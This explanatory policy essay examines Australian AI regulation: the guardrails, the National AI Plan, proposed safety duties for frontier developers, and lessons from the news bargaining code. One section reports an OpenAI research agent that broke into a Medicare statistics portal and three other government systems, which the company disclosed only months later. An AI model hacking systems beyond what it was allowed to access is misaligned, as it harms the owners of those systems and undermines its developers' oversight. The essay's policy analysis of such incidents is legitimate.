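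In September 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails" that companies could adopt immediately. On the same day he proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models, nine of them essentially the same as the voluntary ones. According to Johnson (2025), the mandatory guardrails would have required risk-management plans, testing, complaint mechanisms and third-party assessments. Companies that expected them to become law had a good reason to adopt the voluntary version early.

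The government did not legislate the mandatory guardrails. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing them until reviews had shown where existing law fell short. In October, new guidance built around six practices in effect replaced the voluntary standard, according to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. On 2 December the government published its National AI Plan, which relied on existing law and a new AI Safety Institute funded with just under A$30 million. Johnson reports that the plan gave business what it wanted by halting work on the guardrails.

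The Productivity Commission's argument for relying on existing law is reasonable for many uses of AI. Discrimination law, for example, already applies to an employer that rejects applicants unfairly, whether or not it uses software to do so. The argument is much weaker for frontier developers, because no Australian law clearly required a company in California to test a model for dangerous abilities or to tell the Australian government if the model escaped.

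In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed course again and promised "Australian Standards for AI", which Parliament would enact early in 2027. These would be legal requirements, unrelated to the eSafety Commissioner's industry standards. His release, *AI in Australia's interests*, is mainly about data centers. Their owners would have to pay for new power supplies and grid connections, use less electricity when the grid was under strain, and save water. Albanese also promised that artists would control whether AI companies train on their work. The release mentions safety as one of several requirements that the standards would make easier to check, but doesn't say what a developer would have to do to make a model safe.

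An Office of AI in the prime minister's department would coordinate the design of the standards, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). A week later, six ministers issued the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. In *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*, Fraser (2026) welcomed the renewed energy but asked whether the plan was coherent. The priorities he lists include a digital duty of care, privacy, safety at work, and prices that companies set by watching their customers. None of them deals with a developer losing control of its own model. This had happened in Australia a month earlier, but the government didn't know it yet.

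### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal exercise. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this timeline, based on emails and messages that the government tabled in Parliament.

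The direct harm was small. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or passwords, deleted anything, or kept its access. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the data consisted of totals and had since been made public. The agent also reached three other government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

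The delay angered ministers more than the breach did. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing what Information Age quotes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed a public tip-off inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and nobody opened the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

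A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. The prime minister's office heard of the breach 92 days after it happened. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI noticed the breach, and the last nine passed after the government had been told. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of discovery, as New York will require for some incidents, Services Australia would have received the email at least 26 days sooner. To avoid the rest of the delay, developers would have to monitor their agents as they run, and the government would need a staffed office to receive reports.

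OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologizes for the unauthorized access and the company's handling of it. OpenAI also promised money for cyber defenses and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that staff could now stop a training run if a model used the internet in a way it shouldn't. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). That was a fairly small concession, because reporting burdens a company far less than delaying a model does, and OpenAI could hardly have defended its own record on reporting.

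### Eighteen recommendations

Albanese ordered a rapid review in September. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It initially withheld the full text, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticizes the government's procedures, which worked well against malicious hackers but were not designed for a company's own model breaking in by accident.

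The government's acceptance commits it to less than it seems to. Recommendation 3 is only to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, and Recommendation 8 is for officials to consider changes to criminal law. The government can accept both recommendations and still decide against mandatory reporting and the changes to criminal law.

One possible change is a "failure to prevent" offense, which a company would commit if a model it had developed did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Hacking offenses usually require prosecutors to prove that somebody meant to gain access without permission, which is hard when a model gained the access and no employee knew. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". It is still unclear whether the June breach broke any Australian law,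 according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the breach.

Recommendation 4, by contrast, suggests protecting developers that report incidents and near misses. The protection would be modeled on Australia's "limited use" rules, under which officials generally can't use what a company tells them about a cyberattack to take regulatory action against it. The government needs to offer some protection of this kind. OpenAI found the June breach only because it searched its old records, and a company that feared prosecution for what it found might not search. But if the protection were too broad, prosecutors could struggle to prove the new offense. A sensible compromise would punish concealment much more heavily than an incident the company reports promptly, and let prosecutors use evidence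 they obtain independently.

### The six duties

On the day it released the recommendations, the government announced duties for all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. It defines these companies only as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

| Proposed duty | What the government has yet to settle |
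|---|---|
| Maintain security controls throughout development and deployment | How strong they must be, and whether they cover models that the company never offers in Australia |
| Identify and manage serious risks from its models | Which risks count as serious, and who decides how much risk is acceptable |
| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | How many hours or days a company has, and whether near misses count |
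| Allow independent evaluation of its models | Whether evaluation comes before release, and whether a bad result can stop a release |
| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Whether the regulator can reject a weak one |
| Respond to updated standards and rules as technology changes | Who writes the updates, and how quickly they become binding |

Five of these duties resemble rules that already apply in the EU, and several overlap with California's. But the first could go further than EU law. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape during internal tests. Australia could avoid that dispute by applying its duties to the company and everything it develops, in any country. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was not on sale anywhere, so a law limited to products on the Australian market would not cover the incident that prompted it. When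 reporters asked Albanese whether the breach would have violated the proposed law, he did not answer directly.

The sixth duty could be the most useful if the regulator can write binding rules and update them itself, because Australia would then have a backstop that keeps pace with new models. If companies only have to "respond" to new standards by explaining what they do about them, the duty will add little to the other five.

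A new regulator would enforce the duties with the AI Safety Institute, which would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the regulator could impose "significant" penalties. The government has not said how large they would be, estimated compliance costs, or set a date for the bill. In July it had expected the standards to become law early in 2027. In November, Albanese said only that the government planned to introduce the legislation that year.

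If Parliament passed the law in mid-2027 and gave companies a year to prepare, the duties would begin in 2028, when the next election is due. A change of government could lead to repeal, but the risk is smaller than for the digital duty of care because the opposition seems to want some of the same things. A parliamentary committee co-chaired by an opposition senator, Jonno Duniam, wrote to Albanese in October with early advice on AI. It wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, which is more intrusive than anything in the government's plan. The committee's final report, in November, makes more than 40 recommendations, including a new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

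### Fines, prison and expertise

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, thinks the people who run AI companies should be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". That is true of small fixed fines, but less so of a fine set as a percentage of global revenue, like the one for the digital duty of care. A threat of prison might worry an executive more than any fine, but the executives who decide how to train a frontier model mostly live in California. Australia would have to extradite them, which could take years and would need American cooperation. Criminal liability would therefore mainly affect local managers, who have little say over training.

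Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provided for people to test the models, and how anyone would know they were competent. The society wants the government to set requirements for evaluators and incident investigators. The AI Safety Institute's original budget would pay 30 specialists for four years at A$250,000 each, with nothing left for computing. Britain's much larger institute took several years to build its expertise. Australia can share work with the British and other institutes, but a developer that disputes a test result will want to discuss it with someone who understands the test.

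The rapid review suggests secondments and staff exchanges with frontier developers. These would be the quickest way for officials to learn, but they would increase the risk of regulatory capture if the same few people moved back and forth between the developers and the regulator.

### What happened to the news code

Australia has already tried to make large American technology companies act against their wishes. Its News Media Bargaining Code was meant to get Google and Facebook (now Meta) to pay publishers for news. The government asked for voluntary codes in 2019, but gave up on them in April 2020 and told the competition regulator to write a mandatory one.

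The resulting law relies on the threat of designation. If the treasurer designates a platform, it has to bargain with news publishers over payment. If they can't agree, each side makes a final offer and an arbitrator normally picks one of the two. This encourages reasonable offers, because an extreme one is likely to lose. A platform that refuses to take part risks a fine of up to 10 percent of its Australian turnover.

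In January 2021 Google said it would withdraw its search engine from Australia if the bill passed unchanged. In February Facebook blocked news for Australian users, which also blocked pages belonging to health departments, emergency services and charities. It lifted the block about a week later, after the government agreed to amendments. Before designating a platform, the treasurer would have to consider its existing deals with publishers and give it a month's notice. Parliament passed the amended law on 25 February.

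The treasurer never designated a platform. Google and Meta signed more than 30 deals with publishers, which Rod Sims, who chaired the competition regulator at the time, later valued at more than A$200 million a year. The contracts are confidential, so outsiders can't check this figure. Google had started signing deals before the law passed and might have paid something anyway. But publishers had asked for money for years without getting close to that amount, and the timing strongly suggests that the platforms paid this much because of the threat of designation. The amendments probably also helped, because they let a platform avoid designation by making enough deals.

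In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals with Australian publishers, which press reports valued at about A$70 million a year. The treasurer could have designated Meta under the code, but a platform has to pay only if it carries news, so Meta could easily have avoided paying by removing it. Meta said news made up less than 3 percent of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. It had blocked news in Canada in August 2023 in response to a similar law, and had kept the block in place. Designation might well have left Australian publishers with neither payments nor readers from Facebook, so the threat that worked in 2021 was now much weaker.

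The government responded in December 2024 by proposing a charge on large social media and search companies with more than A$250 million in Australian revenue. A company would owe the charge whether or not it carried news, but could reduce it by making deals with publishers. Meta would no longer be able to avoid paying by dropping news, because the only way to escape the charge would be to give up most of its Australian business. The government first said the charge would apply from January 2025, but was still consulting on its design at the end of that year. Ministers also had to consider President Trump's threat of tariffs over foreign digital rules.

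The news code is imperfect evidence about AI safety. It moved money from one industry to another, whereas a safety duty makes a company spend money on its own safety practices. Some economists also doubted that platforms owed publishers anything, and a company may resist harder when it thinks a demand is unfair. Still, the case shows that a company's response depends heavily on what it must give up to escape a rule. Meta could drop news and keep almost all of its Australian revenue. Google's search engine was harder to separate from news, and Google stayed in Australia and paid publishers.

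### What leaving would cost an AI developer

The proposed AI duties would apply to any frontier company operating in Australia, so a developer could avoid them only by leaving the Australian market, not by removing one feature. Leaving would cost it far more than dropping news cost Meta, but still only a small share of its worldwide revenue.

The cost of staying in Australia depends on what its government asks for that other governments don't. A developer that already writes a safety framework for California and assesses systemic risks for the EU can send the Australian government much of the same material. The figures from here on are illustrative. Suppose a developer earns $150 million a year in profit in Australia.

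| What Australia requires | Extra cost of staying, per year | Cost of leaving, per year | Better choice for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much the same as the EU and California | $20 million | $150 million | Stay |
| The same, plus a demand that no other country makes | $200 million | $150 million | Leave |
| The same extra demand, but the developer is also committed to a data center that it could not use if it left | $200 million | $250 million | Stay |

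A middle-sized market can therefore credibly threaten foreign developers as long as it mostly enforces what larger markets require. It can also go further than their rules where doing so adds little burden, for example by requiring faster incident reports. To impose a burdensome requirement that no other market has, it needs allies or some other leverage over the developer.

Australia hopes that data centers will give it such leverage over AI developers. OpenAI is involved in building a massive one on the outskirts of Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The country has plenty of land and potential for renewable energy, and its government wants more such projects. Recommendation 2 of the rapid review is that the government keep encouraging frontier developers to do research, training and safety work in Australia "to maximise leverage"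 with them.

But a developer could stop selling to Australians and keep using a data center in Australia. A news website needs Australian readers, whereas a data center near Sydney could train models for customers in Japan or the United States. If the developer only rents computing power from another company that owns the building, the owner could also find a new tenant, and the developer might lose little by leaving. The data center gives a developer more to lose by leaving the Australian market only if the law makes compliance a condition of using it.

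In its October letter, the parliamentary committee said that security agencies should get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. Its final report also recommends conditions on companies that train advanced models there, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. The July plan for standards already covers data centers and AI training, so the government could write the safety duties into the same approvals. A developer that stopped cooperating would then risk losing the use of the site as well as its Australian customers. The regulator would still need milder penalties for ordinary breaches.

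Timing also affects bargaining power. Before construction starts, a developer can take its project to another country, and a government that wants the jobs and investment has a reason to weaken its rules. Afterward, the developer or its landlord has spent the money and can't move the building. Australia plans to legislate while companies are still deciding where to build, when their threats to go elsewhere are most believable. The government would do better to publish the main duties before companies commit themselves, and keep the power to update the details, than to promise gentle treatment now and impose tougher rules later. Developers would expect the tougher rules and either stay away or demand guarantees.

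However, the more a region relies on a developer for investment, or a hospital relies on its model, the harder it becomes for ministers to support a regulator who wants to punish that developer. Facebook's block on news in 2021 put pressure on the government within a week, even though Australians could still read the news elsewhere. The pressure would be greater if a developer withdrew a model that thousands of businesses had built into their software, although businesses that could switch quickly to a rival model would be less affected.

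A developer is less likely to withdraw from Australia completely than partially. It could keep selling its older models there and release each new one a few months late, blaming the delay on the wait for an independent evaluation. It would lose little revenue, and Australian companies competing with foreign rivals that used the newer model would do much of the lobbying on its behalf. The government could weaken this tactic by accepting tests that a trusted foreign institute had already carried out and by setting a deadline for its own tests.
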